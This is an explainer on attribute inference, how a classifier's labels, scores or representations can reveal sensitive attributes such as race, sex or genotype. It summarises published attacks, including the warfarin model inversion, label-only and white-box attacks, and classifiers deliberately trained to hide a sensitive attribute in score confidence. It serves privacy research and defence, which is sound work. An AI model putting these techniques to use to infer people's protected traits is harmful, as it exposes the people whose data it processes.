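# Removing sensitive attributes from a trained classifier so that its outputs do not reveal them

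## What a classifier releases and who might learn from it

A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank might use one to predict from a loan application whether the applicant will repay, and a hospital might use one to predict from a chest X-ray whether the patient has fluid around the lungs. Developers train a classifier on past cases with known outcomes, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match those outcomes well.

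A classifier takes a description as its input, x, and predicts the attribute its developers are interested in, called the target attribute, y. Inputs nearly always contain information about other attributes too, and one that the classifier's outputs should not reveal is called a sensitive attribute, s. For example, a loan application can hint at ethnicity or health through an address, a job or a pattern of spending. People can miss such hints entirely. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models that predicted patients' race from X-rays and other scans with high accuracy, although human experts know of no obvious sign of race in those images.

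A classifier's predictions of the target y can reveal information about the sensitive attribute s to people who should not have it. A filter is any change to the data, training, model or outputs that makes s harder to infer while keeping the predictions useful.

A classifier's outputs can reveal a sensitive attribute without anyone intending it. For example, a hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, split evenly between groups A and B. In group A, 30% repay their loans, compared with 70% in group B.

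| | Repay (y = 1) | Default (y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (s = 0) | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Group B (s = 1) | 350 | 150 | 500 |

Someone who knows only these totals will guess an applicant's group correctly half the time. Suppose the lender's classifier predicts every outcome correctly. It labels 500 people as likely to repay, and 350 of them are in group B, so someone who sees that label and guesses B will be right 70% of the time.

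### Labels, scores and logits

Much of the research on this problem uses neural networks. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement. A series of layers turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation, z, which has 1,024 entries in the paper's main network. A final prediction layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. A fixed formula then converts this sum, called a logit, into a probability, called a score.

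For a yes-or-no question with a single logit, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). An applicant with a logit of 0.85 gets a score of 0.70, meaning a 70% estimated chance of repayment. The lender then applies a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and classifies the applicant as "will repay". This predicted class, without the score, is the hard label. ŷ denotes whichever of these outputs the classifier releases.

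Converting a score to a hard label loses the most information. Applicants with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label. Converting a single logit to a score loses nothing except through rounding, because anyone can invert the formula. With one logit per class, the score for class i is e^(logit i) divided by the sum of e^(logit j) over all classes j. This conversion does lose information, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the scores unchanged. For example, logits of 2.00 and 1.15 give the first class a score of 0.70, and so do logits of 5.00 and 4.15, but someone who receives the raw logits can tell the two cases apart.

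Releasing only hard labels therefore seems cautious, but it makes the outputs less useful than probabilities would be. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) notes that customers can combine probabilities from several services, and that operators collect outputs to monitor and improve their decisions.

### Who learns what about whom

In this field, an adversary is anyone who tries to infer s from what the classifier releases, whether or not they mean harm. Trying to infer s for a particular person is called attribute inference. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) recommend in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks, that any account of a threat name the caller who runs the classifier, the data subject whose record goes in, and the adversary. One, two or three people may fill these roles, and the right defence depends on which roles the same person fills.

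**A user queries the classifier about someone else.** A mortgage broker submits a client's file to a bank's system and gets back a score. The broker is both caller and adversary, and the client is the data subject. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, study an adversary in this position, with race and sex as the attributes at risk. Their adversary knows nothing about the classifier's internals but has auxiliary data, which are records of other people whose s is known. The adversary runs those records through the classifier, trains a second model to predict s from the outputs alone, and applies that model to the client's output. The attack works on hard labels as well as scores. Aalmoes and colleagues draw the auxiliary data from the same population as the classifier's training data, which they concede favours the adversary.

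Many adversaries know more than the classifier's output. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces attribute inference to work on a model that predicts the right dose of the drug warfarin for a patient. An adversary who had the predicted dose and some background facts about the patient could infer sensitive genetic markers. Part of such an inference comes from the background facts rather than from the classifier. The adversary also need not be the person who queried the classifier. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks in which the adversary practises on their own queries, then exploits a report that the service produced for another customer and that was later shared, leaked or stolen.

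**An operator receives outputs computed on a user's private data.** In this case, the photograph or medical record stays on the user's device or stays encrypted, and the operator receives only the result. For example, McConvey (2026), in *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device*, reported in July that Incode had released an age-estimation tool that runs on the user's device. New online safety rules prompted the release. The user is both the caller and the data subject, and the possible adversary is the operator who supplied the classifier.

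Malekzadeh and colleagues asked how much such an operator could learn when the user has strong protections. The operator sees only ŷ, once per person. The input and every intermediate computation stay hidden, and the user may even inspect the model's parameters. One of their motivating cases is an insurance company that announced it was analysing videos of customers' faces for signs of fraud. Even if the video never left the customer's phone and the company received only the probability of fraud, the company could have trained the classifier so that this number also encoded something else about the customer. In experiments, the researchers inferred whether a person was white from a classifier's probability that the person was smiling.

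In the same experiments, the outputs of classifiers trained with no such intention revealed little about s. But Malekzadeh and colleagues also observe that any classifier's output reveals something about s when s and y are correlated, as they are among the lender's applicants.

**Someone holds the model and reads its representations.** A company that licenses a model, an engineer who maintains it or a thief who copies it can see both z and ŷ. Partial access can be enough to see z. Some services run a network's early layers on the user's device and send z to the cloud for the rest, partly to keep the input private. But z can still reveal sensitive attributes. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to predict gender from photographs of faces, then trained an attack model to predict race from the first network's z. The attack was right 62%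 of the time, against 43% for always guessing the most common race, although gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data.

Medical models behave similarly. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), attack models recovered patients' sex and age from the representations of every network studied. Race was harder to recover. The simplest attacks often did no better than chance, but a small neural network succeeded. Making it impossible to reconstruct the original input from z does not guarantee that z hides s either. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that a representation useful for predicting y can still carry information about s whenever s is correlated with y or with the features that help to predict y.

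However, z can reveal s even when ŷ does not. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane that differ in colour and shape. Both properties depend on the same two coordinates but weight them differently, so a classifier's answer about colour gives no clue to shape, while someone who has the coordinates can work out both. Similarly, the prediction layer of a disease model may give no weight to the combination of features that indicates race, but an adversary with access to z can train a new layer that does. This makes it harder to protect s from someone who holds the model than from someone who sees only its outputs.

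Some services blur the boundary between these two kinds of adversary by returning explanations along with their predictions. An explanation may list which parts of the input mattered most, or give the gradient, which measures how the output would shift with small changes to each part of the input. Oksuz and colleagues point out that for a linear model, one query that returns a gradient is enough to identify every weight, even if the service does not publish its parameters.

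### Neighbouring goals

Hiding who was in the training data is a different aim. Successful membership inference reveals that the developers trained the model on a particular person's record, whereas attribute inference can reveal sensitive attributes of people whose records the developers never had.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record changes the likely result of training only slightly. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, explain why it does not prevent attribute inference. A pattern across the whole population reveals s, and that pattern remains when any single record is removed.

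Equal treatment of groups comes closer to the goal. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the positive label equally often in each group, so a hard label by itself reveals nothing about s. Aalmoes and colleagues propose fairness training as a defence for this reason. Equalized odds, another common standard, requires equal error rates only among people with the same true outcome. The lender's perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors, but an observer can still guess the group correctly from its labels seven times in ten.

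### Origins in database security

The problem became prominent in the 1980s, in databases whose users held different levels of security clearance. Administrators could block a user from reading a restricted record, but the records the user could read sometimes implied what the restricted one contained. Researchers called this the inference problem. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center, stress that such a leak can occur without anyone breaking through a security mechanism, because it follows from what the data mean. Clifton (2001), in *Using Sample Size to Limit Exposure to Data Mining*, gives the example of a secret aircraft at a secret base. Supply orders are open to all, so if the base orders a part that only this aircraft uses, anyone who reads the order can infer that the aircraft is there.

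Early defences looked for implications of this strict kind. Clifton (1996) warned that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets, would also find rules that hold only some of the time, which existing defences would miss. In the aircraft example, the base might not order any telltale part but might order an unusual amount of fuel, as do two other bases known to host the aircraft. An observer could then reasonably guess, though not prove, that this base hosts the aircraft too. Clifton proposed releasing a sample of the data too small to yield reliable rules, and acknowledged that this would also hinder people with legitimate uses for such rules. The problem is more acute for a classifier because it is built to learn a reliable rule, so its developers have to block one inference while preserving another from the same data.

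### Where a filter can act

Developers can intervene in four places. They can alter the training data, although deleting the column that records s is seldom enough, because other columns can still reveal it. They can alter the training objective, the quantity that training optimizes, so that it penalizes leakage. In a common version that Song and Shmatikov describe, a second network is trained alongside the main one to predict s from z, and the main network is penalized more the better those predictions are. Developers can also transform a finished model's representations, or change only its outputs, for instance by rounding the scores or adding noise to them.

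Which of these will work depends on the adversary. Rounding may thwart the broker who sees only a score, but an engineer with a copy of the model can skip the rounding step and read z directly. Users who send outputs to an operator they distrust are harder to protect, because the operator normally trains the classifier and would also install the filter.

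## When access to a classifier counts as a leak

Leakage is the difference between how often an adversary guesses a person's ethnicity correctly with access to the classifier and how often the same adversary would do so without it. A correct guess alone does not prove a leak, since the adversary might have made it anyway. Among the lender's 1,000 applicants, the classifier's label raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, a leak of 20 percentage points. This assumes the adversary knows nothing else about the applicants. If their addresses alone let the adversary guess correctly 75% of the time, the leak is how far the address and label together raise the success rate above 75%.

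Kantarcıoğlu, Jin and Clifton based a formal test on this comparison in *When Do Data Mining Results Violate Privacy?* (2004). They divide a person's attributes into public, unknown and sensitive data. The adversary already has the public data and must not learn the sensitive data. Unknown data, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, is not sensitive, but the adversary doesn't have access to it. A classifier that predicts unknown data can still violate privacy, because the adversary may be able to combine its predictions with public data to infer sensitive data.

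In the test, the adversary has auxiliary data on t people. The adversary trains one attack to predict s from public data alone, and another to predict s from public data plus the classifier's output. If the output cuts the error rate by at least p, the classifier is (t, p)-privacy-violating. Writing ρ(t) for the error rate without the classifier C, and ρ(t; C) for the error rate with it, the condition is:

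ρ(t) − ρ(t; C) ≥ p

Suppose an adversary with 500 records makes errors 30% of the time without the classifier and 20% of the time with it. The classifier is then (500, 0.1)-privacy-violating. The same classifier might pass the test against an adversary with 50,000 records, who can train a much better attack without the classifier.

Even a classifier that predicts s itself can pass. In the paper's Gaussian example, each person has a public number and an unknown number, which are correlated and follow bell-shaped distributions centred on zero. The attribute s is 1 if the unknown number is positive and 0 otherwise. When the correlation r is positive, the adversary's best strategy is to guess s = 1 whenever the public number is positive. This succeeds with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is two-thirds when r = 0.5. An adversary with enough records will find that rule unaided, so a published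 classifier that predicts s from the public number does not improve the adversary's guesses. Publishing the exact link between s and the unknown number would not help the adversary either, because the adversary does not have the unknown number.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also ran experiments on datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection used in machine-learning research. They withheld one attribute from the adversary and measured how much a released classifier that predicted it would help. On credit-a, a set of credit card applications, the attack predicted the sensitive attribute correctly 72% of the time without the withheld attribute and 86% of the time with it. The released classifier did not help the adversary until its own predictions were about 80% accurate.

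The lender's figures suggest why such a threshold exists. Suppose the address points to the right group 75% of the time and the label 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the adversary should trust the address, so the label never changes the guess and the measured leakage is zero. But the label still changes how sure the adversary can be. The guess is right 87.5% of the time for the 60% of applicants whose address and label agree, and only 56% of the time for the others. An adversary who acts only on the more confident guesses is therefore right more often than with the address alone, even though average accuracy across all applicants stays the same.

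### Trying every value of the sensitive attribute

If s is one of a model's inputs, an adversary can submit the same record with different values of s and see which version best fits the known facts. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced this method in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), the warfarin study mentioned earlier. Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9.

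The researchers trained a linear model on the records of 2,644 patients to predict the right dose from genes, demographic data and medical history. Their adversary knows a patient's actual dose and some background facts, such as age, race, height and weight. The adversary can query the model, and also knows how common each attribute value is and how large the model's errors tend to be, which researchers often publish. The attack then has four steps:

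1. List every complete patient record that agrees with the known facts, including a version for each possible genotype.
2. Run each record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each record a weight. The weight is higher if the record's attribute values are common and if the predicted dose is close to the patient's actual dose.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the highest total.

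The weight of a record x is π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · … · p_d(x_d), where y is the actual dose, f(x) is the predicted dose, π(y, f(x)) is the probability of the actual dose given that prediction, and pᵢ(xᵢ) is the frequency of the value xᵢ. Multiplying the frequencies treats the attributes as independent, but real attributes seldom are.

For VKORC1, which has three variants, always guessing the most common one is right 36% of the time, while the attack was right up to 58% of the time. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common variant is right 75% of the time, and the attack did no better.

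Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a model on the same patients' data to predict each genotype directly. For VKORC1, it was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack, which they took as a sign that the attack was strong. For CYP2C9, it did not beat the 75% baseline either.

The researchers then tried to block the attack by training the dosing model with differential privacy, which adds noise. With a lot of noise, the attack's advantage on VKORC1 fell to about five points over the baseline. But the noise distorted the recommended doses. In simulated clinical trials, it raised the risk of death and other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard practice, in which every patient starts on the same dose.

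The warfarin attack requires the adversary to know how common each value of s is. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that doesn't require this. The adversary knows a person's other attributes and the true value of y. The attack relies on the model being more likely to predict y correctly, and with confidence, when the record contains the person's real value of s.

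One of their experiments uses Adult, a US census dataset, and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The adversary wants to know whether a particular person is married. The adversary submits the person's record twice, once marked "married" and once marked "single", and compares the results:

- If only one version gives the correct income bracket, the adversary chooses that version.
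- If both versions give the correct bracket, the adversary chooses the one with the higher score.
- If neither does, the adversary chooses the one with the lower score, where the model was less confident in its mistake.

Mehnaz and colleagues also designed an attack that needs only hard labels. The adversary queries the model about many people, keeps the records for which only one value of s gives the correct label, and assumes that this value is the true one. For a decision tree trained on Adult, this produced 9,263 records, of which 78% had the right marital status. The adversary then trains an attack model on these records to predict s from the other attributes and y, and applies it to everyone. Rounding the scores or adding noise to them does not stop this attack, because it never uses them. Like the attacks in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), it also needs no auxiliary data.

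Against the same decision tree, the score-based attack identified marital status correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for guessing "single" every time. But this comparison makes the attack look more effective than it was, because the adversary already knew everyone's income bracket. Mehnaz and colleagues report counts that can be used to test a simpler rule: guess that everyone earning more than $50,000 is married and everyone else is single. That rule is right for 24,686 of the 35,222 people, only 63 fewer than the attack's 24,749.

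The adversary may still have learned from the model that people with high incomes are usually married. But that is a fact about the population, and the attacks worked equally well on people whose records were not in the training data.

In the same study, the researchers trained a decision tree on a much smaller dataset, a survey of 331 people, to predict how they like their steak cooked. They then tried to infer each person's age group. For 75 people, the tree predicted the correct steak preference with only one of the four age groups, and the label-only attack found the right age group for 96% of them. Taste in steak is unlikely to be that closely tied to age, so the tree had probably memorized details of individual respondents, although the dataset was too small for the researchers to hold some people back and check.

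### The imputation objection

Mehnaz and colleagues compared their attacks with random guessing and with always choosing the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans argue that these baselines are too weak, because an adversary who knows a person's other attributes can impute s, or predict it from those attributes without using the model. The imputation adversary trains on auxiliary data and picks the most probable value of s given the known attributes. An attack reveals something about the model only if it does better than this adversary.

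To test earlier attacks against imputation, Jayaraman and Evans built two large datasets. One has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the other has about 1.7 million US census records from 2019. They trained neural networks on 50,000 records from each, to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had and whether a person earned more than $90,000. They then measured how often each method inferred a sensitive attribute correctly:

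| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospital: gender | Hospital: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Score-based attack of Mehnaz and colleagues | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Imputation combined with the model's score | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The score-based attack did worse than imputation in three cases out of four, and in those three it also did worse than guessing the most common value. It did especially badly on race because it does not account for how common each of the seven categories is. The combined method multiplies the imputed probability of each value by the model's score for the true y. It did better than imputation every time, but by only one to five points, which Jayaraman and Evans regard as similar performance. Some of this gain may not come from the model, because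 the attacks use the true value of y, while the paper's formula for imputation uses only the other non-sensitive attributes.

Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Jayaraman and Evans point out that the people most at risk are often those with a less common value of s, and that an adversary may only want to identify some of them with confidence. In their second experiment, the adversary therefore ranks 10,000 patients by how likely they are to be Hispanic, and the researchers check what percentage of the top 100 are. Choosing patients at random would give 28%.

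They also varied how many auxiliary records the adversary had, and added a white-box attack, in which the adversary can see inside the model. The adversary takes records of people whose ethnicity they know and marks every one of them "Hispanic". Some neurons respond more strongly when that entry is true than when it is false. The adversary finds the ten neurons with the strongest correlation and uses a weighted average of their responses to rank new patients. The table gives results for black-box and white-box attacks that also use imputation:

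| Auxiliary records | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Access to the model made almost no difference with 5,000 records. Imputation did worse than chance with only 50, and white-box access doubled the success rate. Black-box access helped a little when data was scarce, but the gain was usually within the margin of error.

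The gap was wider in the census data, where the adversary tried to find Asian people, who make up about 6% of the records. With 500 auxiliary records, imputation was right for 25% of its top 100 and the white-box attack for 82%. But with only 50 records, imputation was right for 55%. More data should not make an adversary less accurate, so the imputation model was probably poorly trained at 500 records, and a better one would narrow the gap. A weak baseline makes a leak look larger than it is, whether the method was poorly chosen or carelessly applied.

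White-box access also exposed particular people whom imputation missed. Even when the adversary had 5,000 records, the white-box attack rated about 76 patients as very likely to be Hispanic whom imputation rated as unlikely to be. About half of them were Hispanic, compared with 28% of all patients.

Jayaraman and Evans then removed the exposed Hispanic patients, 39 on average, from the training data and retrained the model. On average, 23 of them remained exposed and 11 others became exposed. Training with differential privacy did not help either. In the census data, the white-box attack's success rate rose slightly, from 85% to 88%, when the adversary had 5,000 records. The attack was also about as accurate for people outside the training data as for people in it. These results suggest that the model revealed patterns in the population rather than details of particular records.

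### Which baseline is right

The warfarin study shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Its results for VKORC1 support three different conclusions:

| Baseline | What it measures | The attack's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common variant | What the adversary gains from the model and the background facts together | Up to 22 points |
| A predictor trained directly on the patient data | What the model adds for someone who already has such data | None: the attack was about 5 points worse |
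| The same attack on patients outside the training data | How much patients were exposed by contributing their records | About 3 points |

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) favours comparison with people outside the training data. It also describes a dispute over US census statistics in which the result depended on the baseline. John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, stated that an attack on the published statistics could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population and reidentify 17%. Critics replied by comparing the attack with simple baselines, such as random reconstruction. The attack demonstrated no vulnerability when compared with a baseline that assigned people the majority race or ethnicity.

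These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether a model can violate someone's privacy by teaching an adversary facts about the population. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that it cannot. They discuss a method that predicts a person's ethnicity from their name and neighbourhood. The prediction changes if the person moves to another neighbourhood, so in their view it describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than the individual. They compare it to applying the finding that smoking causes cancer to a particular smoker, which they consider science and not a privacy compromise.

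*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the concern that a broader definition of privacy would forbid too much. If anything an adversary learns from a release counts as a privacy violation, then publishing the link between smoking and cancer violates every smoker's privacy.

Jayaraman and Evans accept this argument when the population statistics are already public, because the adversary could make the same inference without the model. But often the statistics are not public. A hospital may keep its patient records private and release a model trained on them, and an adversary can then use the model to learn patterns they had no other way to learn. The computer scientist Graham Cormode argued in 2011 that this is a privacy risk if it leads to more accurate inferences about individuals, whether or not their own records were in the data.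 Jayaraman and Evans add that the person harmed has no reason to care which kind of inference caused the harm. That person also cannot prevent the inference by withholding their data.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bun and colleagues ask whether a release harms people by revealing what is in their records, and comparison with people outside the training data is a good way to measure that. A developer deciding whether to release a classifier needs to know what it will allow others to infer, including about people who never contributed any data. The right test for that compares what an adversary can infer with the classifier and without it, as the 2004 test does. The result depends on how much data the adversary has, so a convincing test has to try several amounts, including small ones.

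The argument about population statistics also does not apply to every adversary. The mortgage broker who submits a client's file already has all the classifier's inputs. Unless the model has memorized the client's own record, the broker can learn only general patterns from its score. But an insurer that receives a score computed from a video on a customer's phone never sees the video. The score depends on that customer's face, so it can reveal something about the customer that the insurer could not have worked out even with perfect knowledge of the population.

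## How much an output can reveal

An insurer that receives only a score can learn no more about a customer than the score contains. Aalmoes and colleagues prove an exact limit on what an adversary can infer from a binary hard label. Scores can reveal more than such a label, and so can the explanations that some services return with scores.

### The best attack on a hard label

Suppose s and the label ŷ are each 0 or 1, and the adversary sees only ŷ. The adversary has only four ways to guess s from ŷ: always guess 0, always guess 1, guess ŷ, or guess the opposite of ŷ.

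Balanced accuracy, the average of an attack's accuracy within each group, is a fair measure for comparison. An attack that always guesses 0 is right for everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, so its balanced accuracy is 50% regardless of the groups' sizes. The same is true of an attack that always guesses 1.

An adversary who guesses the same value as the label has a balanced accuracy of:

½ [P(ŷ = 0 | s = 0) + P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)] = ½ [1 + P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)]

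Here P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) is the share of group 1 that gets the positive label. The two sides are equal because everyone in group 0 who doesn't get label 0 gets label 1. Guessing the opposite value reverses the signs of the last two terms. The adversary picks whichever rule works better, so the best possible balanced accuracy is:

(1 + d) / 2

where d is the demographic parity gap, the absolute difference between the groups in how often the classifier gives the positive label. Choosing among the four rules at random doesn't help, because the result is only an average of theirs.

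The lender's perfect classifier gives the positive label to 30% of group A and 70% of group B. The gap d between these rates is 0.4, and the best attack guesses a person's group correctly 70% of the time.

Plain accuracy can miss such a leak when one group is much larger. Suppose 900 of the lender's 1,000 applicants belong to group B, with the same repayment rates as before. Someone who guesses B every time is right 90% of the time, and using the label can't improve on that, because B is the larger group among people with either label. But the label still reveals something about group membership, since group A makes up 21% of the applicants labelled "default" and only 5% of those labelled "repay". The best balanced accuracy is still 70%.

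In Aalmoes and colleagues' experiments, the adversary tried all four rules on the auxiliary data and kept the best one. The formula matched the attack's measured accuracy except when d was close to zero, where the adversary sometimes chose a rule that did slightly worse than chance on new people.

### Why an accurate label has little room

Within a group, the share of positive labels can differ from the true share of positive outcomes only because of errors. False positives raise it and false negatives lower it, so a classifier that is wrong about 5% of a group gives a share within five points of the true one. Let g be the true gap between the groups in how often y = 1, and let e₀ and e₁ be the classifier's error rates in the two groups. Then:

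d ≤ g + e₀ + e₁

For the lender, g is 0.4. With a 5% error rate in each group, d can be at most 0.5 and the attack can be right at most 75% of the time. It can reach 75% only if every error in group A is a wrongly predicted default and every error in group B is a wrongly predicted repayment. If repayment and group were unrelated, the attack could be right at most 55% of the time with the same error rates.

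An inaccurate label can reveal much more about an applicant's group. A classifier that labels everyone in group A "default" and everyone in group B "repay" is wrong about 30% of each group, so the bound allows a gap of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1. Its label reveals each applicant's group exactly, yet it predicts repayment correctly 70% of the time.

An accurate label's gap d also can't be much smaller than g, so forcing d to zero reduces accuracy whenever the true rates differ.

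In the datasets that Aalmoes and colleagues used, the predicted labels sometimes revealed about as much about race and sex as the true outcomes would have, and sometimes more. MEPS contains records of patients' use of medical services, and the classifier predicts whether a patient uses them heavily. The reported true gaps are 0.07 by race and 0.13 by sex. The attack on the labels had balanced accuracies of 53% for race and 55% for sex, which correspond to label gaps of about 0.06 and 0.10, close to the true gaps. On COMPAS, where the classifier predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the attack reached 62% for race and 57% for sex, which correspond to label gaps of about 0.24 and 0.14. One of the two true gaps was only 0.05, so the labels exaggerated at least one of the differences.

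### Why scores have more room

A score can separate two groups even when the label doesn't. Imagine a second lender, half of whose applicants repay in each group. Its classifier gives one of four scores:

| Score | Share of group A | Share of group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 0.4 | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| 0.6 | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| 0.9 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

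Half of each group scores above 0.5, so d is zero and the label reveals nothing about group membership. But the classifier is more confident about group A, perhaps because those applicants have longer credit histories. An adversary who guesses A for scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and B for all other scores, is right 80% of the time.

In general, the best attack looks at each possible output and guesses the group in which that output is more common. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' outputs:

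TV = ½ Σ |P(ŷ = o | s = 1) − P(ŷ = o | s = 0)|

The sum runs over every possible output o. For the second lender, the four differences add up to 1.2, so TV is 0.6. With a two-valued label, both differences equal d, so TV equals d. The formula also covers labels with many classes and lists of scores. If the adversary knows other facts, such as an address, those facts and the score together count as one output.

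The total variation distance (TV) is zero only if every output is equally common in both groups. Aalmoes and colleagues prove the matching result for scores: the best attack can do no better than 50% exactly when the score is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute s. Turning a score into a label can lower TV but never raise it, so a label never reveals more than the score it came from.

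When there are more than two groups, the number of possible outputs also limits what an adversary can infer. An adversary who sees one of two labels can name at most two groups, and will be wrong about everyone in the rest. With five groups, balanced accuracy therefore can't exceed 40%, however strongly the label depends on s. This limit doesn't apply to scores, which can take many values.

Total variation distance (TV) describes the best possible attack, and real adversaries may fall short of it. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) therefore defines "attribute inference advantage" as the most that any adversary in a stated family, such as all linear models, can gain. When there are two groups and the family includes every possible attack, this advantage equals TV.

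Aalmoes and colleagues compared labels and scores from ordinary classifiers, which they trained without race or sex as inputs. The table shows the balanced accuracy of their attacks:

| Dataset and target | Race from label | Race from score | Sex from label | Sex from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census: income over $50,000 | 56% | 61% | 58% | 68% |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 62% | 62% | 57% | 57% |
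| MEPS: heavy use of medical services | 53% | 60% | 55% | 62% |
| LFW: age over 35, from a photograph | 61% | 61% | 78% | 79% |

Scores revealed clearly more than labels in the census and medical data, and almost nothing extra in the other two datasets. In the census data, scores also revealed more than the true outcomes would have. Neither gap in true outcomes between groups was above 0.20 there, so someone who knew each person's income bracket could guess either sensitive attribute with at most 60% accuracy, compared with 68% for sex from the scores. The scores probably reflect inputs such as occupation and marital status, which are related to sex in ways that a single income threshold doesn't capture.

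A weaker attack would have missed much of what the outputs reveal. About 90% of the people in the census data are white, so an attack model trained in the usual way nearly always predicts "white", and its balanced accuracy for race was 50%. Aalmoes and colleagues used auxiliary data to choose a prediction threshold that balanced the errors in the two groups. This change alone raised balanced accuracy to 61%.

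### Hiding an attribute in a score's confidence

The second lender's classifier revealed group membership by accident, but Malekzadeh and colleagues showed how an operator can make a classifier do this on purpose. They call such a classifier "honest-but-curious", a term from cryptography for someone who follows an agreed procedure but tries to learn as much as possible from what they receive. The classifier is "honest" because it predicts y accurately and "curious" because its outputs also encode s.

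The simplest design combines two classifiers, one for the target label y and one for the sensitive attribute s. The operator rounds each prediction to 0 or 1, multiplies the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, and adds the results. The output is 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. Anything above 0.5 means y = 1, as a user would expect, but the operator can also read s from the exact value.

A user who inspected that model would find a second classifier inside it. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore also trained single networks of an ordinary design to do the same job. Their method uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an output is. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 give the same label, but their entropies are 0.29 and 0.81 bits. The training objective, which the network tries to make as small as possible, depends on the person's group:

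- For s = 0, it is β_y × (prediction error on y) + β_s × (entropy of the output).
- For s = 1, it is β_y × (prediction error on y) − β_s × (entropy of the output).

The network learns to give scores near 0 or 1 to people with s = 0 and scores closer to 0.5 to people with s = 1, while keeping both on the correct side of 0.5. The weights β_y and β_s set the balance between predicting y and encoding s. The operator can then recover s by checking whether the entropy of the output is above a threshold.

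The researchers tested this on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with smiling as the target attribute. The table gives plain accuracy for four sensitive attributes. The first column of results is calculated from the proportions in the training images and shows how well someone could guess s from whether the person was really smiling:

| Sensitive attribute | From the true smile label | From an ordinary classifier's score | From a score trained to reveal s | From a classifier built to predict s |
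|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 78% | 79% | 89% | 93% |
| Sex | 67% | 68% | 94% | 98% |
| Heavy makeup | 59% | 61% | 85% | 89% |
| Wavy hair | 63% | 58% | 72% | 77% |

The classifiers deliberately trained to reveal a sensitive attribute detected smiles with 91.7% to 92.0% accuracy, about the same as the ordinary classifier's 92.1%. Giving the sensitive attribute more weight in training raised the accuracy of inferring sex from the outputs to 96%, and releasing logits instead of scores raised it to 97%. Smile accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point in both cases.

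The 68% for sex from the ordinary classifier is not evidence of a leak, because about two-thirds of the training images show women and guessing "female" every time does nearly as well. The 79% for open mouths arises mostly because people tend to open their mouths when they smile. Malekzadeh and colleagues concluded that ordinary two-class classifiers revealed no more than an adversary could already infer from known correlations in the data.

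A hard label could not have secretly encoded sex nearly as well. In the training images, 56% of women and 41% of men are smiling, so the gap in the true labels is about 0.15. If a label is 92% accurate overall, the bound on d limits the attack to a balanced accuracy of about 70%, even if every error falls on men. The 94% in the table corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at least about 91%.

The method also worked on UTKFace, a set of about 24,000 photographs, with gender as the target and white or non-white as the sensitive attribute. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random person from one group above a random person from the other (0.5 is chance). Attacks on the ordinary classifier's output did no better than chance at inferring race, but the AUC was 0.89 for the classifier trained to reveal it. That training lowered the AUC for gender from 0.97 to 0.94.

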